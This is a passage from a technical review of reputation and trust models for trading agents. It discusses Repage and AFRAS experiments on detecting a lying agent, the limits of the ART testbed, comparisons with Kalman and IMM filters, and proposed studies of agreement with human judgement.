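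Agents that used Repage, the system with five labels, identified the liar better with the richer messages. When all the agents used Repage, their own opinion of the liar and the reputation they attributed to it both fell significantly. In mixed groups, the reputation fell in all four comparisons and their own opinion fell in two. Agents that used another model, L.I.A.R., showed no significant improvement in any comparison.

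Nardin and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and suspect that some feature of Repage, or of its implementation, explains its improvement. They also measured only the liar's reputation. If the richer messages had lowered every agent's reputation, the liar would have seemed easier to identify even though the honest agents were no better at telling it apart from the others. Because Repage's five weights work like probabilities, the result supports sending more detail but not fuzzy representation in particular.

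The defence is therefore a reasonable argument that a society of AFRAS agents would benefit from exchanging fuzzy sets. It is less convincing for an open market, where agents with different models need a common format and many sources offer only a score. It also doesn't explain why AFRAS gained so little from its own experience. The agent could have widened a seller's reputation when that seller's errors varied, then bought fewer opinions from sellers with wide reputations. But it ranked agents by reputation and bought from those at the top, with no separate rule for width.

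A stronger objection to the ART testbed is that it leaves out the vague judgements that first motivated AFRAS. Every painting in ART has an exact value and every appraisal has a measurable error, so the games test how well an agent handles uncertainty about sellers. A better test of fuzzy representation would be a market in which human owners rate their purchases in words and agents compete to satisfy them.

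### Comparisons with tracking filters

Tracking filters, such as the alpha-beta filter described earlier, are strong crisp alternatives to fuzzy sets because they can adapt to change and some also represent uncertainty. A Kalman filter stores an estimate and its variance. Suppose a seller's estimated quality has a variance of 100 and a single rating has a variance of 300. The filter gives the new rating a weight of $100/(100+300) = 0.25$, and the variance of the estimate falls to 75. AFRAS would give the same rating a weight above 0.5, however noisy the rating was.

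If AFRAS beats a program that stores only one number, the advantage may come from representing uncertainty at all, rather than from using fuzzy sets to do it. A Kalman filter also represents uncertainty, but with two ordinary numbers, so beating it would be better evidence that fuzzy sets help.

According to *Convergence of agent reputation with alpha-beta filtering vs a fuzzy system*, AFRAS had earlier performed well against a Kalman filter. Such a result depends on the filter's assumptions. A filter tuned for steady sellers reacts slowly to a sudden change, while one tuned for frequent changes follows random noise too closely. A fair comparison would tune both methods on one group of sellers and test them on another.

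In *Noise Detection in Agent Reputation Models Using IMM Filtering*, Carbo, Garcia and Molina (2008) built ART agents that filtered noise out of reputations. They used a Kalman filter and an interacting multiple model (IMM) filter, which combines several filters with different assumptions about how a quantity changes. One filter might model a seller as staying the same and another might model a sudden drop, and the IMM filter gives more weight to whichever fits the latest observations. This addresses AFRAS's difficulty in deciding, after a surprise, whether a seller has changed or was always erratic.

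Carbo and Molina-Lopez report that tests showed clear differences in performance between the IMM agent's trust model and its strategy, but not between those of AFRAS. Strategy can therefore distort the ranking of crisp models as well as fuzzy ones.

### Testing agreement with human judgement

If fuzzy trust resembles the way people judge, it could help an agent predict its owner's judgements of sellers, even in a market where it did not increase the agent's earnings. Testing this would require people to judge the same sellers as the agents.

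A researcher could show each participant a series of delivery records and ask how well "reliable" describes each seller. The researcher would then fit a fuzzy model and a crisp one to half the answers and test their predictions on the other half. Both models should have the same number of adjustable settings, because a trapezoidal fuzzy set has four for every word and may fit past answers more closely than a simple threshold just because it is more flexible. Participants should also judge some records twice, since the consistency of a person's answers limits how well any model can be expected to predict them.

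The 30-person study by Nunes and colleagues, described earlier, did not test this, because it concerned explanations of crisp trust scores.

Agreement with people would not guarantee good decisions either. An owner who overreacts to one late parcel may abandon an excellent seller, and an agent that predicts the owner perfectly will recommend the same mistake. A study could measure agreement and decision quality separately by asking participants how satisfied they were with past orders and which seller they would use next, then checking those choices against the sellers' later deliveries.
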